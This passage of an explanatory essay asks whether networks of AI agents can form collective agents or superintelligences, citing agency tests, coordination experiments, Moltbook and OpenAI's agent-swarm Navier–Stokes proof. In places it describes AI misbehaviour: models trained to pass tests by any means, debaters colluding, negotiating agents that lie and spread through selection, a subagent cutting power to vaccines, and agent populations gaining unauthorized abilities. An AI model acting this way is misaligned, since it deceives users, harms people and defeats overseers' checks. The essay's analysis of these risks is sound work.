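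### Trivial agents and groups that cannot be agents

Without a further condition, a stone would pass the test. If every possible outcome satisfies a stone's goal equally, lying still is as good a choice as any, and the stone is perfectly rational. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its rules for acting differ between at least two situations.

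A thermostat shows how strict this is. It turns the heating on whenever the room is below 18 degrees, as if it were pursuing warmth. Suppose an electrician miswires it so that "on" cools the room. An agent that wanted warmth would start switching it "off" when the room was cold, but the thermostat keeps switching "on", because its rule doesn't change in response to what its actions do. The robot vacuum cleaner might fail for the same reason, even though it arguably meets List and Pettit's conditions.

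The next result gives three conditions under which a group of such parts cannot add up to an agent. First, every part of the supposed agent follows a fixed rule, which stays the same however the rest of the system works. Second, every change in the simple model corresponds to a change somebody could make in the detailed one. Third, the simple model keeps apart all the situations to which the supposed agent responds. If all three hold, the combination isn't a non-trivial agent, however many parts it has, even if it consists of a million thermostats.

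The result fails without the condition about keeping situations apart. For example, a heater might come on only below 10 degrees, while a simple model records only whether a day is "cold", meaning below 15. On cold days, the heater usually stays off in a mild autumn, when most of them are around 12 degrees, but usually comes on in a hard winter, when most are around 5 degrees. In the model, the heater seems to have changed its policy for cold days, although only the weather has changed.

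This result would be a useful safety guarantee for a network of simple devices. It is much less reassuring about AI agents, which can change their plans when they discover that their tools work differently than they expected. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a first example and want a fuller theory of when collective agents form. One use they have in mind is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. If the debaters colluded, they might form a collective agent with some other goal, so a proof that they couldn't form one would make the method more trustworthy.

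### Same citizens, different voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group comes to being an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and citizen i gets the benefit

U = aᵢ·q − bᵢ·q² − dᵢ·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world's total. The first two terms mean that pollution brings the citizen benefits that fade and eventually reverse, and the last is the harm from everybody's pollution. The simulation then changed how much individual citizens liked pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The question was how well somebody could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one goal.

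Jørgensen and colleagues compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides. The researchers trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' tastes into changes in each country's goal, then tested it on 500 changes it had not seen. For comparison, they measured the error from assuming that pollution would stay the same after each change.

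| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents cut the error by 95 percent under VCG and by about 89 percent under median voting. It made predictions about 9 percent worse under the random dictator rule.

The VCG result was guaranteed in principle, because adding up the citizens' benefits gives A·q − B·q² − D·Q², where A, B and D are the sums of the individual numbers. The country then maximizes a formula of the same form as a single citizen's, so it is exactly one agent. The median result is more interesting because no similar algebra guaranteed it. The random dictator result is harder to interpret. At any moment each country obeys one goal-directed person, but that person keeps changing, so the country has no steady goal.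 Some of the error is also unavoidable, since no model can predict who will be drawn.

This is a proof of concept with invented citizens, and Jørgensen and colleagues say they preferred simplicity to realism. Still, the countries and citizens stayed the same throughout, and only the way of combining their choices varied. If real networks behave similarly, inspecting each AI agent in a network would not be enough to tell whether the network was an agent. The inspector would also need to know how the agents reach joint decisions.

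### Riedl's guessing game

Nobody has yet published results from this test on a working group of language-model agents, though Jørgensen and colleagues suggest it. The closest experiment, in Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), uses a different measure. Groups of agents played a guessing game that earlier researchers had tried with people. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk, see one another's guesses or find out the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

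Agents that all think alike do badly in this game. Suppose there are ten agents and the target is 37. If they all guess 4, the total is 40, which is too high. If they all then guess 3, the total is 30, which is too low. They can go back and forth forever without reaching 37, because ten identical whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. To win, they have to make different guesses, for example with seven agents guessing 4 and three guessing 3.

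In the main experiment, Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The rest received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Some agents used their personas to explain their guesses, including one that cited its experience herding cattle to justify its opening guess.

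To judge whether a group was more than a collection of individuals, Riedl measured synergy, the information that several agents' guesses carry together but not separately. The method starts with two agents and asks how much their present guesses reveal about their next ones. It then divides that information into four parts:

total = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone. If A and B always make the same guess, an observer who has seen A's guess learns nothing more from B's. Synergistic information is available only from both agents together. Suppose A and B each guess high or low at random, and what happens next depends only on whether their guesses matched. Neither guess alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together are enough, so all the information is synergistic. Measuring synergy resembles the calculation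 in Tononi's theory of consciousness, but Riedl warns against taking synergy as a sign of consciousness or sophisticated thinking, since it also occurs in very simple systems.

Another version of the measure tests whether the group's total error predicts its next error better than the summed contributions of the individual guesses do. Small samples tend to exaggerate such numbers, so Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent made which guess, and others shifted the agents' guesses in time so that they no longer lined up.

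Synergy appeared in all three conditions, but it was faint. On the measure that uses the group's error, only about 3.5 percent of individual groups gave a statistically significant result, fewer than the 5 percent or so expected by chance. The effect became clear only when Riedl pooled the groups, so an observer watching one group could not have reliably told that anything collective was going on.

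Personas made the agents differ from one another more consistently, and the instruction to think about others increased the differences further. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. Even then, adding a third agent to the most informative pair contributed almost nothing. The agents seem to have adjusted to the shared feedback and lined up in pairs, which is weaker than the tight integration that the word "mind" suggests.

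The groups that looked most like a team also didn't win significantly more often, and the evidence that the instruction improved success by raising synergy fell just short of statistical significance. Riedl found that synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination, perhaps because a group needs both a shared aim and a division of roles. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this kind of analysis because developers often credit a whole "greater than the sum of its parts" when several agents outperform one.

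Results with three other capable models were broadly similar. A small model, Llama 8B, mostly failed to break out of the cycle of guessing too high and then too low, and agents running Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless loops about how to reconcile their strategies with the feedback. Riedl acknowledges that all of these results come from a single game.

Synergy is also different from agency, because agents could produce a lot of synergy without having a goal, and a group could steadily pursue a goal with very little synergy. The experiment suggests that a few words of instruction can change how closely language-model agents fit together, but their goal came from the rules of the game.

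### Five hard cases

In a **market**, buyers and sellers want different things, and nobody is in charge. If a frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises, some people switch to tea, and growers elsewhere plant more coffee. A single planner who wanted the greatest total benefit would order much the same changes, and economists can prove that under ideal conditions the changes would be identical. Such a market could pass the causal test. It does worse on List and Pettit's conditions, because the price reflects what people know, but the market forms no judgment about coffee and has no procedure for correcting its mistakes. Real markets also have bubbles and pollution, which the planner would avoid, so the single-agent model works for some questions and fails for others.

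A flock of starlings looks more like a single creature than any market does. When a hawk dives, the flock splits, flows around it and closes up again. Simulations can produce similar movements from a few fixed rules, such as staying close to one's neighbors and flying in the same direction. If real birds followed only such rules, the result about fixed parts would apply, and the flock would not be a non-trivial agent under a simple model that distinguished the relevant situations. One could test whether the flock is an agent by training a hawk to catch only the birds that turn away from it. If the flock were an agent with the goal of survival, it would learn to turn towards the hawk. Individual birds can learn, so the outcome isn't obvious, but the flock's movement alone proves very little about whether it is an agent.

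A **company** is List and Pettit's standard case. It keeps records, sets aims and has procedures for settling disagreements, and those procedures produce commitments that outlast the people who made them. By the causal test, a company is an agent to the extent that it stops its staff from putting their private interests ahead of its aims. If a tax on sugar makes a drinks company move into bottled water, a model with one profit-seeking decision-maker predicts the move well. The same model fails if the head of bottling blocks the change to protect a cousin's sugar contract.

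A **botnet** is a collection of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal operator. A hundred thousand of them may attack one website at the same moment, which a model with a single goal-directed decision-maker predicts well, but that decision-maker is the operator. If the website moves to a new address, simple bots keep attacking the old one unless the operator notices and sends new orders. The causal test therefore identifies an agent only when the model includes the operator, and the beliefs and aims that List and Pettit's conditions require are in that one person's head. A botnet can do as much damage as many imagined network minds, but it is closer to a tool than to a mind. That could change if the bots were AI agents that could make their own plans when they lost contact with the operator.

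**Identical copies that never communicate** are the most misleading case, because they can appear coordinated without being a collective agent. Suppose a thousand copies of one model each advise a different household, and a quirk in the model makes them all recommend the same dishwasher. Sales jump, and rival manufacturers see what looks like a coordinated campaign. If someone then tells one copy that the dishwasher catches fire, that copy stops recommending it, but the other 999 continue. A single agent advising all thousand households would have stopped recommending it to all of them. The copies may still share aims that come from their training, and a bad habit repeated across a thousand copies can do a lot of harm.

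Even a shared goal is not enough to make several machines act as one agent. An example from Jørgensen and colleagues can be pictured as two programs choosing a file format. If both choose the old format, each scores 1. If both choose the new one, each scores 2. If they choose differently, both score 0. Once both use the old format, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may never change. A single agent in charge of both programs would always pick the new format.

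Two machines would act as one if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice. Copies can also coordinate in another way. A copy that expects its twin to choose exactly as it does has only the two matching outcomes to compare, and it will pick the better one without exchanging messages. But being alike is a disadvantage in Riedl's game, where agents that always guess the same number can never reach 37. In Riedl's preliminary trials, groups won more often when the models' answers were more random, presumably because this helped the copies to differ. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could coordinate much more easily because they exchanged messages.

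### Whether group agents are only a way of speaking

Many philosophers think that talk of group agents is only a convenient description. They rely on the sensible rule of crediting a system with no more intelligence than one needs to explain what it does. If the beliefs and aims of a company's members explain everything the company does, then "the company wants" is shorthand, and treating the company as a separate agent explains nothing further.

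Some critics use the discursive dilemma against List and Pettit. Suppose the flood-defense group votes on P, that the river will rise above the wall, and on Q, then uses logic to derive its decision on evacuation from the results. Agent B accepts P but opposes evacuation, and sees that honest voting will lead to one, so B votes against P. The majority now rejects P, and the town stays put. Officially the group believes that the river will stay below the wall, although two of its three members think the opposite. Somebody who treated the group as a single agent would look for evidence about the river to explain this belief and find none, because the belief resulted from B's wish to prevent an evacuation.

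This is a strong objection to the idea that every organized group has a mind of its own. It is weaker against the causal account, which makes no claim about what exists over and above the members. On that account, a group counts as a single agent if describing it as one predicts its behavior well. If members constantly manipulate the votes, that description will often predict badly, and the group won't qualify. The critics' example then rules out a particular group, but leaves open whether others are collective agents.

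The rule about crediting systems with as little intelligence as possible also proves too much if one applies it down to a system's smallest parts. Brain cells could in principle explain everything a person does, but people still predict one another from beliefs and desires because tracking the cells is hopeless. Jørgensen and colleagues make the same comparison and note that some thinkers regard a single human mind as a collection of smaller agents, in which case no level is more real than the others.

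The objection holds only as a warning about blame. As the botnet shows, treating a swarm as one agent can help predict what it will do but badly mislead us about who was responsible. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses words such as "planning" and "colluding" only to describe patterns in AI agents' behavior, without implying understanding or moral agency. It still lists, among the possible failures, a population of agents acquiring abilities that no single agent has and that nobody authorized.

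How an engineer can best stop such a group depends on which description fits it. If the group is a thousand copies that never communicate, switching off one has no effect on the rest, so the engineer can work through them one at a time. The quickest way to stop a botnet may be to cut off its operator. If the group is a collective agent, the engineer should expect the remaining members to change their plans when one disappears and to keep pursuing the same goal.

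## Whether many agents are more capable than one

A group can act as a single agent without being any cleverer than its members. A committee may pursue the same aim for years and still make worse decisions than its chair would have made alone. Claim 3, that a network mind would be more capable than its parts and more capable than people, therefore needs its own evidence. A network could also be more capable than its parts but not more capable than people. For example, a thousand beginners who vote on every chess move may play better than any one of them and still lose to a grandmaster.

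### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. One that ran ten thousand times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organization in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it could have ideas that people would not reach in any amount of time.

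Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality), a network of AI agents would most obviously be the collective form. Bostrom thought that a collective would do best on problems that split into parts its members can solve and check separately. He suspected that some problems could be solved only by a quality superintelligence. But he also thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, and that a collective might become a single mind if its members became connected closely enough.

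### Testing a group against its best member

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to do better on a task than its best member working alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write this as

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here x is the task, fᵢ(x) is what agent i achieves alone, I is the way the agents interact, and g is what the group achieves. Beating the average member isn't enough, because a group could do that by letting its best member answer. Li and colleagues also require the group to succeed without a hierarchy or protocol designed in advance. Most hospitals would not qualify, because they rely on both.

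Whether a group of agents outperforms its best member can depend on whether one scores a whole exam or a single question. Suppose three agents answer three yes-or-no questions. Agent A gets only the third wrong, B only the first and C only the second. Each scores two out of three, but the majority is right every time, so the group beats its best member on the exam. On each question, however, the group's answer is one that some of its members already had. To find an answer that none of them had, the agents would have to combine partial results, for example by having one agent prove a step that another needs.

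The formula also leaves out how long the best member may work. Ten agents that each search a tenth of a library will find a misplaced book sooner than one agent searching alone. If everyone has to stop after an hour, the group can find books that the lone agent can't. If the lone agent may take ten hours, it can find the same books, and the group's only advantage is speed.

### Why adding agents helps

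The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 why a majority can be more reliable than its members. Suppose each agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The middle column below shows how often the majority is right. The last column shows how often it is right if, half the time, all the agents give one shared answer, which is also right 60 percent of the time.

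| Agents | Independent mistakes | One shared answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

If 101 agents are each right 60 percent of the time, and they all give the same answer to half the questions but answer the rest independently, the probability that the majority is right is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79. No number of agents can raise it above 80 percent, because extra votes don't help when every agent gives the same answer. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A thousand copies may therefore be no more accurate than a much smaller number of independent agents.

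Voting also makes a group less accurate than its individual members when those members are usually wrong. If each agent is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 independent agents is right about 2 percent of the time. Voting is therefore most useful on questions that the members can usually answer on their own.

Groups do better on hard problems when they can recognize a correct answer. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof, and a program can check whether a proof is valid. The chance that at least one of 100 independent agents succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 1,000 agents, success is almost certain. The failures don't matter because the answer isn't chosen by majority vote. But one agent that made 1,000 independent attempts in a row would have the same chance, so the group is only faster. More copies also don't help if the model has a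 blind spot that makes the proof impossible for it to find.

### Why the help runs out

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that nobody can divide limits how fast the whole job can go. If s is that part and N is the number of workers, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a job would take one agent 100 hours, and five of those hours have to happen in sequence, ten agents finish it in 14.5 hours, 100 agents in just under six hours, and 10,000 agents in five hours and 34 seconds. No group can finish in less than five hours, so the speedup never exceeds twentyfold.

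Amdahl's formula overestimates the gain from adding workers, because it assumes that they never get in each other's way. Ten agents form 45 pairs that may need to talk, and 10,000 agents form almost 50 million. Economists account for duplicated work and similar losses with a number called λ (lambda), the "stepping on toes" parameter. A team of N works N^λ times as fast as one member, so a λ of 1 means no waste. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about the same as for human teams. At those values, 100 agents work 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but use four to ten times as much total labor to do the same work.

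Adding agents can make a group less accurate. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian magazine report, describes a game used by researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard to test this. Each agent sees part of a national flag and guesses the country. The agents then share their guesses until at least 85 percent of them agree for three rounds in a row, or the rounds run out. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. The best size is probably specific to this game, but the camps show how agents can lose the advantage of independent evidence when they share their guesses.

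### The Superminds Test

Li and colleagues tested whether collective intelligence appears by itself in a very large population. They used Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, whose claimed membership had by then passed two million. They planted "probing agents" that looked like ordinary members, posted problems with known answers, and did not steer the discussion afterwards.

The hardest posts were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult problems in many subjects. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 percent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 percent. On Moltbook, at least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19 percent of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14 percent. These rates were low mainly because 98.4 percent of the posts received no comments.

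Only 35 questions attracted any discussion. The discussions reached the right answer for three of them and contained it for four, whereas GPT-5.2 alone got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. Those gaps are too small to mean much, since GPT-5.2 got only three right when Li and colleagues ran it again on the same questions. The content of the comments is more informative. About three-quarters were superficial or irrelevant, and many praised the question without trying to answer it.

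A second set of posts needed only school arithmetic, but the facts were spread across several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while comments from other probing agents gave the number of games she played each year and her points per game. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from an ordinary member. In the other 10 discussions, 12 comments attempted a solution and 11 were correct. The ordinary members could evidently combine information from several sources, but they seldom tried.

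The easiest task was counting. A probing agent posted a number and a rule, such as "add two", and the next agent only had to continue the sequence. Thirty-five of the 50 posts got no response. The other 15 got 17 replies, only six of which continued the sequence correctly.

These results are good evidence that putting a great many agents on one website doesn't create a superior mind, but weak evidence about what agents can do when they share a task, because nobody had asked the members of Moltbook to solve anything. Many of the members may not have been active, since the security researcher Gal Nagli said his agent had registered accounts there in bulk.

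Agents that work together on a task have improved quickly. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes that he had expected people to need to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies. He now thinks AI can also learn to organize work.

### Ten thousand agents and a famous problem

The most impressive result from agents with a common task came in September 2026, when OpenAI put about 10,000 of them to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so if the equations allow it, they sometimes stop describing real fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution since 2000.

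OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company heard rumors on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the institute's prize problems, and set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents looked for a proof that the fluid always stays smooth, and others for a case in which it doesn't. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.

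Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to other groups. They also replaced the model with a better version partway through. One group reached a solution about 88 hours after the start. The solution describes a whirlpool that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster.

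People therefore chose the problem, decided where to send the agents and carried ideas between groups. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On average, an agent wrote roughly 48,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, for every message it sent. This is consistent with David Chalmers's suggestion that a group may do clever things mainly because its members are clever. It doesn't settle the matter, since one message with the right idea can be more useful than a large amount of other text.

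Mathematicians accept the proof, although they find it very hard to read. It is 166 pages long, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on the same problem, called it "a terribly written paper". OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Lean code compiled as expected, and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said there was a consensus that the proof is correct.

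Lean can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that somebody still has to check that this statement matches the real problem. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize money.

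OpenAI's solution uses a smooth outside force to push the fluid, which the official rules allow. In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that the fluid's speed can become infinite without an outside force. When the Hindustan Times reported their claim, the two had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

The agents built on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine reports that both OpenAI and the pair of Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies having seen their work before they published it, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Scientific American notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes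 proof followed a method similar to theirs, while its Euler proof used a completely different one. The Euler proof, which therefore owes less to the rival team, came from the group of 100 agents rather than the group of 10,000.

### Finishing sooner or solving more

Nobody knows whether one copy of OpenAI's model could have found the proof alone, because the company hasn't tried. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in about a century of agent time. With Ord's values for λ, a single agent would have needed between one and six years to make the same progress. Ord made his estimate for a different model, so these figures are only a rough guide. They still show how a group of agents can seem able to solve problems that one agent can't when the group is only faster, since hardly anybody would start a computation that takes six years.

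Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, gives the swarm little credit for the proof. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview that Understanding AI quotes, crediting a very powerful model instead. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Testing this would be expensive. NPR estimates from OpenAI's public prices that the Navier–Stokes work alone cost $6 million to $10 million. Brown's remark suits OpenAI, which sells models, but he would be unlikely to play down his own specialty without a reason.

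*Understanding AI* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more agents helped much less. A team of 100 was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Another famous proof seems to have come from a much smaller team. In November Alpöge announced a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean specialists certified it the next day. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of the mathematics. Several copies of Claude may have worked on the proof, so it isn't an exact comparison with the swarm, but nobody has credited it to thousands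 of agents.

Naam, whose doubts about self-improvement rest on similar reasoning, argues that extra agents mostly add speed. He compares several rates of diminishing returns. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling it takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are even worse in the long run. A group might gain five points on a test by growing from 10 agents to 100, then need 1,000 agents for the next five points and 10,000 for the five after that.

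Naam concludes that the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic or worse returns for solving harder problems. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much higher returns. In one model he criticizes, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and in another, doubling research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's AI models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

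He admits that the experiments are imperfect and too few. Some of the flattening may also come from the tests, because a score with a maximum has to level off eventually. The blog Noahpinion, which published his argument, suggests in its introduction that the small gain from adding copies may not matter much if the models themselves keep improving at the present rate.

One experiment suggests that a team of agents can outperform a single agent even when the single agent has plenty of time and computing power. In September, researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, compared the two. According to Understanding AI, the teams scored higher on some tests, and the single agent failed one task entirely. A likely reason is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long task, a single agent may lose track of its early work, while a team can divide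 the material among its members. The teams helped most on long tasks where somebody could check progress along the way, as in much scientific research. Understanding AI cautions that the result may not hold beyond a few examples.

### The case for groups as a route to superintelligence

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider coordinated groups of agents one of four plausible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They would call a system superintelligent only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and finished in perhaps a tenth of the time.

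The first argument is that people already become more capable by working together, though on a smaller scale. A research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. AI agents could go further because they can exchange information much faster than people. A human chief executive hears from most of the staff through layers of managers, who each leave something out, while an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly. Copies of an AI could also share what they have learned, or start with the same memory of earlier work.

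The other argument relies on the number of instances that could run at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together increase the effective supply of computing about tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, companies could run about ten billion instances for each one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. If each instance matched a person and ran many times faster, they find it hard to see how the instances together could fall short of superintelligence. Ten years is a long time for such a trend to last, though, and they acknowledge that it might not.

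This is less opposed to Naam's view than it seems, because Naam asks how much a larger group gains over a smaller one, while Genewein and colleagues compare the group with human organizations. A swarm that only saved time could do nothing its best member couldn't do alone with unlimited time, but it could still make a discovery before every laboratory on Earth. That speed is enough for the part of claim 3 that concerns people. A bank that needs a week to repair a security flaw is exposed if a swarm finds the flaw sooner, even if one agent working alone would have taken a year to find it.

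Genewein and colleagues are more tentative about whether a group of copies could become cleverer than its members. They attribute the gains of human organizations to parallel work and specialization, and think that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from parallel work. Specialization helps people because training takes years and few have time to learn both surgery and accounting, but two copies of a language model already have the same knowledge of both. Developers could train one copy as a specialist and duplicate it thousands of times, though Genewein and colleagues think there are arguments on both sides about how much that would add.

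## Where a collective's own goals could come from, and why they might harm people

Connecting computers does not give them a goal. A cable carries one machine's output to another, and adding more cables doesn't change that. Telephone exchanges have passed signals to one another for over a century without developing any aims, and nobody has explained why one more connection should make the difference. This is the best objection to claim 4, that a network mind would have goals of its own that conflict with human welfare, and it applies even if every machine on the network is highly intelligent.

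The objection is right about cables, but the machines they connect are now often AI agents, which have tasks from their owners and habits from their training. A group of agents could therefore end up pursuing a goal that no person chose, meaning that we could predict what the group does by treating it as one agent with that goal. Such a goal could come from the tasks people set, from training the agents share, from competition between agents, or from conventions that develop as they interact.

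### Tasks that people set

Most groups of agents pursue a goal because somebody gave them one. That goal can conflict with human welfare if the person who set it was malicious or left something out of the instructions. Both problems can also occur with a single machine, but a group adds another way for instructions to go wrong.

Suppose a hospital tells a managing agent to cut the electricity bill by a tenth without affecting patients. The managing agent asks a second agent to reduce consumption on the third floor but leaves out the condition about patients. The second agent, which never saw the original instruction, switches off a refrigerator full of vaccines. The group is now pursuing a lower electricity bill and nothing else, a goal that nobody at the hospital asked for and neither agent chose. Large organizations have the same problem, and the usual remedy is to pass on the original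 instructions in full.

### Aims from shared training

Training can give a model a tendency that its developer never specified. If a developer rewards a model for writing code that passes tests, the model may learn to write good code, or it may learn to get past tests by any available means. As long as the tests are hard to cheat, the two tendencies look the same and earn the same reward. Every copy of the model then has whichever tendency the model learned.

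Whether the copies would help one another depends on the goal they learned. If each copy wants its own code to pass, their goals differ and they could end up competing. They have a reason to cooperate if they want the code to pass no matter which copy wrote it. A developer who trains agents in teams and rewards the whole team may be encouraging this shared goal. Researchers cannot easily check which of the two goals a model has.

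### Selection among competing agents

Competition can change what a population of agents does without changing any single agent. Suppose customers use AI agents to negotiate discounts, and 1 percent of the agents lie about offers from rival shops. Lying works, so customers recommend those agents, and the ratio of liars to honest agents, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by 10 percent a month. After four years the ratio has grown about 97-fold, so nearly half the agents lie. After eight years about 99 percent do, though no customer or agent intended this.

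The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people expect AI to be ambitious because human intelligence, the only high intelligence they know, came from natural selection, which is inherently competitive. Engineers design AI, so it need not have inherited a drive to dominate. This is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory's model would seek power by nature, but a weaker reason to trust a market in which owners copy the agents that win and delete the ones that lose, because that process is also a kind of selection.

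Selection of this kind favors agents that do well for themselves or their owners, often at the expense of the rest, so it doesn't by itself produce a common goal. It would favor a group's goal only if it acted on whole groups, for example if companies kept their most successful teams of agents and scrapped the others. Selection also requires variation, and copies of one model with the same instructions differ little.

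### Conventions that nobody chose

Researchers have watched groups of language models develop conventions in laboratory experiments. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used a naming game, a standard experiment on how groups settle on a word. Each group had 24 copies of one model. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

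Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters. The instructions described a two-player game without mentioning a group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group. The groups settled on a single letter anyway. Three of the four models reached agreement within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

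Some of the ten letters won much more often than others, although all were equally good. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. In 10,000 trials, copies of Llama 3.1 with no memories chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third encounter, they chose M about 56 percent of the time. From then on, agents met M more often in successful encounters, which made them choose it even more often.

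The bias came from how the model responded to failure. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout that history, an unbiased agent would choose Q just as often, but Llama 3.1 chose it only 45.1 percent of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased even when its members, tested alone, are not. This holds when the members are tested with blank memories. But every copy responds lopsidedly to failure, and a tester could find this by giving one copy an invented history. With two possible letters and five remembered encounters, there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories to try. A working agent may have read hundreds of pages of messages, which have too many possible versions for anyone to test them all.

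The experimenters also tested how firmly a group held to its convention by adding agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter the group had started with. The 2 percent figure comes from groups of 48 running Llama 3, where a single agent was enough. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

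In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that anything new emerged. They say the simulation's code makes agents discard their other options after a match, so the agents trivially repeat the winning letter. They also suspect that the models' training data described such experiments and that the models were reproducing the known result. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move.

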